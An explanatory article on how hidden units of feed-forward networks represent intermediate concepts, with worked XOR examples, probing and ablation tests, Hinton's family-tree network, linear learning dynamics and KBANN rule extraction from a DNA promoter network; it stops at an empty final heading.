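# Intermediate Concepts in the Hidden Units of Feed-Forward Networks and How Output Units Combine Them

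## What a hidden unit computes and when it counts as a concept

A feed-forward neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into a score for each possible answer. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input units hold the data, the output units hold the scores, and the units in between are called hidden units. Each unit after the input layer computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it, and nothing loops back. Grosse explains in the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons* that hidden units get their name because nobody can say beforehand what they should compute, so training has to determine it.

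Training determines what each hidden unit computes by gradually adjusting the strengths of the connections until the network's scores are right on a large set of examples. The resulting hidden units have no labels, but some are easy to label. Grosse shows a network for handwritten digits in which the connections into many first-layer units form small pictures of oriented edges, which later units use to locate the pen strokes. An edge at a certain place is an intermediate concept, meaning a property of the input that hidden units register and later units use to compute the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, defines a concept more broadly, as a distinct and reusable piece of information that one can recognise across contexts. Under this definition, a concept need not have a natural description in human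 words. A researcher who looks only for properties that can be named will therefore miss any that can't.

### From inputs to scores

Take a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wᵢⱼ, sums the products, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function φ:

hᵢ = φ(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ)

The result hᵢ is the unit's activation. A common choice for φ is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output unit for answer k then computes a score, the logit:

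yₖ = cₖ + vₖ₁h₁ + vₖ₂h₂ + …

Here cₖ is another bias, and vₖᵢ is the weight from hidden unit i to output k. When the network must choose among several answers, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities as a last step.

The second equation is useful because it lets us list, for any input, which hidden units raised a logit, which lowered it, and by how much. Each term vₖᵢhᵢ is one hidden unit's contribution to the logit for one answer, and these contributions plus the bias add up exactly to that logit. However, the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a unit that adds 3 to every logit has no effect on the answer, even though its contributions are large.

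A hidden unit's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine how that response affects the rest of the network. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow two terms from neuroscience, calling what the unit responds to its receptive field and what it affects its projective field. They treat the unit's contribution as the composition of the two. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, but its contribution can be, so a very active unit may be lowering an output. Studying only what activates the unit would miss this. In a network with several hidden layers, the contribution equals activation times outgoing weight only for units in the last hidden layer. Earlier units act through later ones, so researchers estimate their contributions from gradients.

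### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the classic small example because no single weighted sum can compute it. If one could, some score ax₁ + bx₂ + c would be positive when the output should be 1 and negative when it should be 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which together give a + b + 2c > 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) require c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which together give a + b + 2c < 0. These results contradict each other, so the network needs a hidden layer, and there is more than one way to build it.

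Network A is the solution in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, also use for teaching:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B goes about it differently:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | A: h₁ | A: h₂ | A: y | B: h₁ | B: h₂ | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
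| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network A, h₁ counts how many inputs are on. The unit h₂ fires only when both are on, and its outgoing weight of −2 cancels the count, since the two contributions on (1, 1) are +2 and −2. In network B, h₁ instead represents "the first without the second", h₂ represents "the second without the first", and the output adds them. The two hidden layers also discard different information. A gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations, so later layers cannot recover which input was on. B distinguishes those two inputs but gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations.

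Networks A and B give identical answers on all four inputs, so checking those answers can't reveal which concepts are inside. They give different answers on (½, ½), an input they were not designed for, where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. This shows that the networks differ, but one still has to look at the hidden units to learn how.

This also holds beyond tiny examples. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution for two-layer linear networks and found that many of them allow almost any pattern of hidden activity. They even chose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items trace the shape of an elephant while the outputs stay correct. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, though requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not constrain it. The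 hidden layers of trained networks may therefore be less arbitrary than the equations alone allow.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain nondegeneracy assumptions, if two models behave identically, an invertible affine map (a linear mixing plus a shift) converts the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. A and B fall outside these assumptions, because A gives two inputs the same activations while B gives them different ones, and no invertible map can connect the two. Even when the theorem applies, the linear mixing can spread what a single unit computes in one network over many units in the other.

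### Three tests for an intermediate concept

Researchers have no agreed standard for what a concept is. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) takes its criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who required, among other things, that concepts apply to things in the world and act as causes and effects in the mind. Work on hidden units mostly uses three tests. A unit passes the selectivity test if it responds when a given property is present and not otherwise. A layer passes the decodability test if a simple classifier, usually a linear one known as a probe, can identify the property from the layer's activations. The intervention test is passed if changing the activation changes the network's answer in the way we would expect if the activation represented the concept.

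Researchers combine these criteria in different ways. Barez and colleagues combine selectivity with intervention in their example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", is near zero elsewhere, and can push the output towards or away from blue-related things when someone manipulates it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, likewise requires both coactivation and a functional role. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between internal states that merely carry information, those that carry it in a usable format, and those that the system actually uses. They don't rank these notions because, they argue, each serves a different kind of research. But it is hard to explain how a network arrives at its answer without considering which states it actually uses.

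The tests can give different results even on the exclusive-or networks. If we add to network B a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with an outgoing weight of zero, it fires exactly when both inputs are on. The unit is therefore perfectly selective, and a probe can decode "both on" from the layer, but changing h₃ has no effect on the output because its outgoing weight is zero.

The hidden layer of network A does not encode whether the first input is on, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations and no decoder can tell them apart. Someone who looked only at the inputs that excite h₂ might well still label the unit "the first input is on", because h₂ fires only when that is true. But this selectivity is one-sided, since h₂ often stays inactive when the first input is on.

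A property can also be decodable when no single unit is selective for it. In network A, h₁ − 2h₂ computes "exactly one input is on", so a linear probe can decode that property perfectly. But neither unit is selective for it, because h₁ is highest on (1, 1), where the property is absent, and h₂ is zero whenever the property is present.

To get the last combination, we can add a hidden layer in front of network A that only copies the two inputs. By the argument about weighted sums, no linear probe can decode "exactly one input is on" from the copies, and neither copy is selective for it. Yet switching either copy between 0 and 1 always flips the answer, just as a change in that property should. The intervention changes a value from which the concept is computed, in a layer where the concept itself is not yet linearly decodable.

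Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could decode from a trained network and what affected its answer. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and carries a list of activations for each patch, to count squares and rectangles. To test whether activations affected the answer, they copied a patch's activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, a linear probe recovered the total count from the patches containing objects with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, yet copying an object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The study tested only one model on synthetic images, with 20 pairs of images.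 Work on language models gives some support to the finding that decodable activations may not affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers broke up the activations behind a probe for truthful and deceptive answers, intervened on the pieces, and concluded that many of those the probe relied on were readouts that did not drive behaviour.

Whether information can be decoded also depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no linear decoder can extract. A sufficiently powerful decoder would extract it, but would be doing the visual system's work itself, which is why probes should be kept simple.

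### Ablation

The most common intervention is ablation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablate a unit by forcing its output to zero, leaving the rest of the network intact. They do not retrain the network afterward, because retraining can let it recover accuracy after losing many of its units.

Ablating h₂ in network A leaves y = h₁, so the outputs over the four rows of the table become 0, 1, 1, 2. Only the output for (1, 1) is wrong, as expected if the label "both on, therefore no" is correct. Forcing h₂ to 1 on the input (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to −1, which is also consistent with the label.

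Some researchers set the unit to its average instead of zero, and this choice can change which inputs the network gets wrong. Here, any output above ½ counts as "yes". With h₁ at zero, A's outputs are 0, 0, 0, −2, and the network wrongly rejects (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average of h₁ over the four inputs is 1. With h₁ held at 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, −1, and the only error is that the network accepts (0, 0).

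In a network with one hidden layer, ablating a unit by setting its output to zero only removes its contribution to the output units. In a deeper network, it also changes the activations of later units, sometimes in ways that hide the effect of removing the unit. Freiesleben cites experiments in which removing neurons that looked meaningful barely affected performance, and counts this as evidence against single-unit concepts. This is some evidence, but the effect could be small because the unit does little or because other units carry the same useful information. Ablating one unit at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

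Passing the intervention test does not make a description unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or and enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of units and connections, that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also tested just two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network, and 159 different ways of mapping those algorithms onto it passed perfectly.

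Network A is a small example of how such multiplicity arises. Its hidden unit h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If the threshold for "on" is between 0 and 1, the unit means "at least one"; if it is between 1 and 2, the unit means "both". Here the output unit rules out the second reading, because the output differs between the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), while both hidden units would count as off in each case. Larger networks allow more readings. However, the number of readings fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, so a richer task seems to narrow the possible concepts somewhat. They also accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is only needed to predict and control the network.

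### Local and distributed codes

A concept may occupy one unit or many. In a local code, each unit stands for one thing. Grosse gives the extreme version, a network with a separate hidden unit for every possible input. With inputs of −1 and 1, a unit with weights (−1, 1, −1) and bias −2.5 has a positive total only for the pattern (−1, 1, −1), where the total is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The outgoing weights then copy out the table of answers. Such a network can represent any function of its inputs and is easy to interpret, but it needs 2ᴰ hidden units for D inputs, and it memorises the table and does not generalise to new cases. Network B is a smaller local code, with one unit for each input pattern whose answer is 1 and none for the others.

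In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. A local code needs eight units for eight items, but three on-off units can tell them apart if each item gets its own pattern, such as 101 or 001. Removing a unit from the local code deletes one item, while removing the first unit from the distributed code merges the items in pairs, such as 101 with 001, whose patterns differ only in that unit. A researcher who expected one unit per item would find that every unit responds to four items and that removing any unit affects all eight.

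Distributed codes can also use similarity. If the first unit stands for "animal", the outgoing weights the network learns for that unit apply to all four animals. Experiments must determine whether the units of a trained network represent shared properties like this one or form patterns in which individual units have no separate meaning.

### Why single units have a special status

Every weighted combination of a layer's activations defines a direction in its activation space, and a single unit is one of infinitely many such directions. If a concept can be a pattern over many units, the argument for inspecting units one at a time rests on the nonlinearity.

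Suppose φ did nothing, so that hidden units passed on their plain weighted sums. One could then mix the units with any invertible matrix Q and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights. Writing W₁ for the incoming weights and W₂ for the outgoing ones, QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ have the same product as before, W₂W₁, and the network computes the same function. The mixed units respond to quite different things from the original ones, and nothing favours either set. (Grosse notes that such a network is no more powerful than a single layer anyway.)

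ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. If the two sums in network B, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, are rotated by 45 degrees before ReLU, they become √2(x₁ − x₂) and 0. On the input (0, 1) the first is negative, so both hidden units output 0 after ReLU, as they do on (0, 0), and no outgoing weights can distinguish the two inputs. The only mixings that outgoing weights can always undo after ReLU are reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors, and neither changes what a unit responds to.

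Barez and colleagues call axes of this kind a privileged basis. Freiesleben, who is otherwise sceptical of single-unit concepts, reports evidence from image networks that such a basis matters, since channels match human concepts less closely after researchers rotate them. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it, especially in superposition, where a layer stores more concepts than it has units.

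### The feed-forward layer of a transformer

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and most of what this section has described also applies inside it. For each position in the text, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream, a list of numbers that every component reads from and adds its own result to. Attention components move information between positions. Between them are the feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, each of which is a one-hidden-layer network that works on every position separately. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, such a layer adds W₂φ(W₁r + b₁) + b₂ to the stream r. Each hidden unit i, or neuron, computes an activation aᵢ from the stream and adds aᵢ times a fixed vector vᵢ, its outgoing weights. The model then scores each candidate token t by taking the dot product of the final stream with a vector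 uₜ for that token. The neuron's direct contribution to that score is therefore aᵢ(vᵢ · uₜ), up to a rescaling step, which is again activation times outgoing weight. The neuron also affects the score indirectly, because later layers read what it has added. The neurons usually outnumber the entries in the stream several times over. They have a privileged basis, but the stream does not, because no nonlinearity acts on its entries one by one. Many current models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of them after a nonlinearity, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

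## A network that learned two family trees

A well-known early attempt to name hidden units used a network with only 30 of them. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained it on facts about two invented families. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to output whoever completes the statement. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the same network to illustrate back-propagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error so that training can adjust them all. In the 2025 talk summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton called the network a tiny language model from which today's large ones descend, and said its small size made it possible to see which features it had learned.

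### The task and the test

One family is English and the other Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer to Charles. Each English person has an Italian counterpart, such as Roberto for Christopher. The twelve relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

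| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the first person, 12 for the relationship |
| First hidden | 6 connected only to the person inputs, 6 only to the relationship inputs |
| Central hidden | 12 |
| Last hidden | 6 |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer |

Every unit after the input applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to its total input x, so its activation lies between 0 and 1. There is no softmax across the outputs, so two can be fully on at once, which the task requires because Colin has two aunts.

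The trees yield 104 questions of this form. (*Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) uses a later version of the data and gives 112 facts, because each aunt and uncle is counted separately.) Hinton trained the network on 100 questions for 1,500 sweeps, after which every correct output was above 0.8 and every other output below 0.2. With 0.5 as the dividing line, the network answered all four remaining questions correctly in one training run and three of them in a second run.

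The test is harder than it looks because the first person in each test question had never appeared in training with the correct answer. A method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would therefore tend to favor other answers. Still, eight trials are not many, and a good score does not require hidden units. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, Quinlan repeated the experiment 20 times with FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, and got 78 of 80 test answers right. Evidence that the network learned intermediate concepts has to come from looking inside the network.

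### Reading a unit from its incoming weights

Hinton chose inputs that don't show what people have in common. Each person has one input unit, which is on when that person is named, so the input patterns for any two people are equally similar. This also makes the first hidden layer easy to interpret. When only person p's input is on, hidden unit i receives the weight wᵢₚ plus its bias. The unit's 24 incoming weights therefore show how it responds to every person, and one can look for what the people with high weights share.

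Hinton interpreted three of the six units that encode the first person. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. Most of the other units give an English person and the Italian counterpart nearly the same weight, so what the network learns about one family tends to carry over to the other.

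None of the six units encodes the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because every relationship in the list, such as "aunt", already fixes the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units only predicts that sex. Hinton expected that a relationship like "spouse" would have pushed the network to encode the first person's sex too. A hidden layer can therefore omit an obvious property of its inputs that the task doesn't require.

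Hinton also suggested describing a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, which avoids claiming that the unit means "old". Described this way, a unit divides the 24 people into two groups, and it is useful if the division helps to express regularities in the data.

Reading weights one at a time fails when several inputs are on together. In the same paper, Rumelhart and colleagues describe a network that decides whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetric about its middle. The weights into one of its two hidden units are about 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The first and last inputs cancel when both are on, so the large first weight alone doesn't show what the unit detects. The unit responds to one kind of asymmetry. The other hidden unit has the opposite weights and responds to the other kind, and either unit switches the output off. The later layers of the family-tree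 network are also hard to read one weight at a time, because their inputs are patterns of activation rather than single named people.

### From Victoria to her father

The central layer combines the person code and the relationship code. Hinton calls it a micro-inference when a unit infers a feature of the answer from features of the person and the relationship. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "has husband", the answer is probably old too. Neither paper lists what the twelve central units learned, so the numbers below are invented to show how such features could produce an answer.

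In the question "Victoria has father", Victoria is English, in the middle generation and in Christopher's branch. The relationship implies that the answer is male and one generation older. If the generations are coded 0, ½ and 1 from youngest to oldest, and "has father" adds ½, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, the oldest generation. The father's nationality and branch are the same as Victoria's. Suppose the last hidden layer now represents "English", "oldest", "male" and "Christopher's branch", and each output unit has a bias of −14 and gets a contribution of 4 from every feature that fits its person. Only Christopher fits all four features, so his unit receives 16 − 14 = 2, which the logistic function turns into 0.88. Andrew differs only in branch, Penelope only in sex and Roberto only in nationality, so each of their units receives 12 − 14 = −2, which becomes 0.12.

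The real network's behavior fits this picture. In all four test cases, Hinton noticed slight activity in the output unit for the matching person in the other family, as one would expect if little besides nationality distinguishes the two.

The named features don't fully explain the network's answers. Both papers show it answering "Colin has aunt" correctly with Margaret and Jennifer, but "English, female, middle generation" also fits Victoria, Colin's mother. Branch doesn't exclude her, because Margaret belongs to the same branch by marriage. The network must be using something else, possibly a shortcut. The only English people with aunts are Colin and Charlotte, who have the same two, so "has aunt" and "English" are enough to determine the answer. *Neural Structural Reasoner* makes a related criticism of the data: "aunt" is supplied as a ready-made label, so a model doesn't have to discover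 that it means a parent's sister. Hinton's features show one way the network could answer such questions, but confirming how it does so would require studying the central units or ablating some of them.

### Why broad distinctions come first

The network learned to represent nationality and generation even though its training data labeled neither. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how such distinctions can emerge, using a simpler network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. A single layer of weights could compute the same function, but it would learn in a different order.

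A slightly extended version of their example has four items and seven properties. All four items grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark, and only the rose has petals. These facts form a matrix of ones and zeros, with a row for each property and a column for each item. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of modes, each of the form s·u·vᵀ. The vector v places the items along some distinction, u shows which properties go with it, and the singular value s measures its strength.

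| Distinction | v (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | s | Learning time | Time without hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | ½, ½, ½, ½ | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals and plants | ½, ½, −½, −½ | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary and salmon | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak and rose | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The split between animals and plants is stronger than the one between canary and salmon because more properties vary with it. If training starts from small random weights and proceeds in small steps, the learned strength a of a mode grows from near zero to s according to

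da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow while a is small, because the signal must pass through two layers of weights and each layer's growth depends on the size of the other. A larger s speeds it up. The time to get from a small value ε to within ε of full strength is about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), and the table gives it in units of τ for ε = 0.01. Without a hidden layer the time is τ ln(s/ε), which is similar for every mode, so the broad distinctions lose their head start.

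The network's prediction is a sum of contributions from the modes, so it can be systematically wrong partway through training. For example, the correct output for whether the salmon can fly is zero. The first mode contributes ¼, because one item in four flies. The second adds another ¼, because the one that flies is an animal. The total returns to zero only when the third mode contributes −½. Between times 3.0 and 4.6, the network therefore half predicts that salmon fly. Saxe and colleagues found this rise and fall in their own example and compare it to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

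The theory makes it unsurprising that the family-tree network learns nationality, since every question about an English person has an English answer. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a similar statistical explanation for language models. However, the theory doesn't explain why one unit should represent generation alone. A linear network has no privileged basis, so each distinction could just as well be spread over all six units. Hinton's weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to read, can't favour single units either. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which stays the same when the hidden code is rotated. It sometimes even led two units to represent the same feature at half strength, because two weights of w/2 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of w. If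 anything favours one unit per feature here, it is the logistic function.

A linear network also can't account for everything the two families share. In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017) studied a tiny task with two parallel halves that have separate inputs and outputs. A linear network briefly learns the parallel during training, but must lose it to reach its best solution. With a ReLU on the outputs, a network can produce the same pattern for both halves and push the wrong half's outputs below zero, so that the ReLU sets them to zero. About 75% of their runs extracted shared structure, which let the network solve the task with two hidden units, where a linear network needs three.

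### How much the labels establish

Hinton labeled three of the six person units and one of the six relationship units by looking at a picture of the weights. The weights establish what each of these units responds to, but neither paper reports ablating a unit to see which answers fail. The main evidence for the labels is therefore the units' selectivity, with indirect support from the held-out questions.

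Another training run might also produce different units. Lampinen and colleagues trained a version of the family-tree network from 100 random starts, with one hidden layer of 12 units and separate relationship inputs for each family. They looked for modes, rather than single units, whose weights for the two families matched more closely than expected by chance. Every run had at least one such mode, and the median was four. But the tree also matches itself if it is flipped left to right and the sexes are swapped. Christopher then corresponds to Francesca, who has Christine's place in the Italian tree, instead of to Roberto. Modes that followed this flipped match were about as common. In Hinton's version both families share the relationship inputs, which should favour the direct match, but two runs are too few to show how stable the named units are.

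### Concepts or something smaller

Units like these may also not be concepts in the ordinary sense. Smolensky proposed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that human intuition represents the concepts people consciously use as patterns of activity over many units, and that a single unit represents something finer than a word. In a model of English past tenses that Smolensky cites, "go" is a large pattern over features such as a rounded sound between a front one and a back one. On this view, only an account at the level of units can be exact, and an account in everyday concepts approximates it, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

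The family-tree network fits this only in part. It represents Colin as a pattern over several units, each of which also helps to encode other people. But one unit encodes generation, which is an ordinary concept. The units therefore represent features of people rather than whole people, but words can still describe those features.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, took the opposing view that thought operates on structured symbols whose parts stay the same from one thought to the next. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts have the same parts. Networks would then matter mainly as a way to implement a symbol system. Smolensky rejected this because it would mean that an exact account in terms of ordinary concepts exists. Roy (2010), in *Is the connectionist notion of subconcepts flawed?*,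 criticises Smolensky's position but notes that both camps treat the basic elements of their systems as meaningful.

Hinton's network lacks the kind of symbol that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. It represents Colin with a pattern over six units next to the input when he is the first person, and with a pattern over the six units before the output when he is the answer. Nothing marks the two patterns as the same person. The network can learn that Colin's father is James, but its structure does not guarantee that it will also answer that James's son is Colin. Hinton acknowledged that having separate codes for one person looks like a serious flaw, and suggested adding a mechanism to translate them into a single standard code.

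## Reading rules out of a network that recognises DNA promoters

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, took rules from the biological literature and built a network in which each hidden unit stood for a conclusion in those rules. They trained the network on examples and then turned it back into rules. The hidden units therefore had names before training, whereas Hinton looked for names for his units afterwards. The remaining questions are how training changes each unit's meaning and how the output unit uses it.

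### Turning rules into a network

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds to start copying a gene. DNA is a string of four nucleotides, A, C, G and T. Biologists number positions from the point where copying starts, so position −10 lies ten nucleotides before it. The original rules form a hierarchy:

- A promoter needs "contact" and "conformation".
- Contact needs "minus 35" and "minus 10", the two regions where the protein binds.
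- Minus 35, minus 10 and conformation (which concerns the twist of the DNA helix) each have four alternative rules that list nucleotides. One rule for minus 10 requires T at −13, A at −12, A at −10 and T at −8.

On their own, these rules are too strict to be useful. The data contain 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, and none of the 106 satisfies the rules. The rules therefore classify every sequence as a non-promoter, which is correct half the time.

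The program KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) translates the rules into a network. The final conclusion becomes the output unit, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and facts about the sequence become inputs. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) give a unit that requires all of P conditions a weight of 4 from each condition and a bias of 4(P − ½). They subtract the bias from the weighted sum, so it acts as a threshold. Contact has two conditions, minus 35 and minus 10, so its bias is 6. When both are on, its total is 8 − 6 = 2, which the logistic function turns into an activation of 0.88. When only one is on, the total is −2 and the activation is 0.12. A conclusion that any one of several rules can establish gets a bias of 2, which a single active input exceeds.

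Each alternative rule also needs its own hidden unit. Suppose a conclusion follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven fed one unit with equal weights, any bias that allowed the first combination to activate the unit would also allow mixtures such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 to activate it. The promoter network therefore has 12 hidden units for individual rules, plus one each for minus 35, minus 10, contact and conformation. It takes a window of 57 nucleotides as input, with four input units per position, or 228 in all.

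KBANN then adds links with weights near zero from inputs that the rules don't mention, so that training can use those inputs. The network then has about 3,000 links, and back-propagation adjusts all of them. The inserted concepts help the reader understand the network, and they also help it generalise. When Towell and Shavlik kept the same wiring but started from random weights, the network generalised less well. With the inserted rules, about 15 training examples brought the error rate within five percentage points of the rate for 80 examples. An ordinary network needed more than 50 examples to come close to its own best rate.

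### Two assumptions about the trained network

To extract rules, Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit is either nearly fully on or nearly fully off. A link then passes on either its whole weight or nothing, so each unit acts as a yes-or-no rule. Extracting the rule means finding which combinations of inputs push the total above the bias. They also assume that training does not change what each unit means, so the unit that began as "minus 10" can keep that name in the extracted rules.

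Small departures from on and off can add up. Suppose four alternative rules feed one unit and each falls one condition short, so that each rule's unit has an activation of 0.12 instead of 0. Together they send 4 × 4 × 0.12 ≈ 1.9, almost the bias of 2, and the receiving unit ends up at 0.48, neither on nor off. A steeper logistic function prevents this. Multiplying its input by 5 reduces the 0.12 to 0.00005. In-between activations also let a unit pass on more information than its name implies, a problem that later work calls concept leakage.

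Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found that the meanings of units "usually are quite stable", but they give no measurement. They expect large shifts when the original rules lack a term that the task needs, because training then alters existing units to fill the gap. Their 1994 paper describes a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, which would help keep the units' names valid.

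### Searching every subset of links

The most direct way to extract rules is what they call SUBSET, their version of earlier published algorithms. For each hidden and output unit, it searches for sets of conditions that guarantee the unit's total weighted input exceeds its bias, whatever the values of the other inputs.

In one example, unit A has equal positive weights from B, C and D, a negative weight of the same size from E, and a bias between one and two times that size. SUBSET finds five rules for A, then drops one that the others make redundant. The remaining four are "B, C and D", "B, C and not E", "B, D and not E", and "C, D and not E".

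The number of subsets doubles with every link. A unit with 7 links has 128 subsets, and one with 228 links has more than 10⁶⁸. Every practical version therefore restricts the search. Saito and Nakano, who published a similar method in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead limited how many subsets the program could collect for each unit, and chose limits that gave about 300 rules per network.

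Long lists of rules also make structure hard to see. The four rules for A amount to "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". If any 5 of 10 conditions were enough, SUBSET would need 252 rules to express what one rule of this form can. They noticed this pattern in SUBSET's output, which led them to their own method, MofN.

### The six steps of MofN

MofN looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". Setting M equal to N gives an ordinary "and", and setting M to 1 gives an "or". The method treats links of similar weight as interchangeable:

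1. Group each unit's incoming links by weight, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove the groups that make no difference to whether the unit is on. Arithmetic alone rules out some. For the others, the program goes through the training examples, sets the group's input to zero, and keeps the group only if some example needs it.
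4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases with back-propagation, because the earlier steps may have changed when each unit is active.
5. Rewrite each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to rules without weights.

Zeroing a group's input in step 3 is a form of ablation, applied to links instead of units.

Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* works through a unit Z with seven inputs and a bias of 10.9. After steps 1 and 2, inputs A, C and F have weights of 6.1, and B, D, E and G have weights of 1.1. If only one of A, C and F is on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the bias. If two are on, the total is at least 12.2, which is above it. B, D, E and G never change the outcome, so step 3 removes them. This leaves "6.1 × (number of A, C and F that are on) > 10.9", which step 6 simplifies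 to "2 of {A, C, F}".

Any bias between 10.5 and 12.2 gives the same rule. With a bias of 10, A and the four small inputs could switch Z on, so the small inputs would matter. With a bias of 12.5, A and C could switch Z on only if one of the small inputs was also on. Within the range, the exact numbers don't affect what the unit does with on-or-off inputs, so the rule can leave them out.

Units with two important groups are harder to simplify. Suppose a unit is on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions in {B, C, D, E} plus 3.5 times the number in {X, Y, Z} exceeds 10. MofN turns this into three rules: any two from {B, C, D, E}, one from {B, C, D, E} with two from {X, Y, Z}, or all of X, Y and Z. If a unit would need more than five rules, MofN leaves the weighted sum as it is. MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially.

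### The extracted promoter rules

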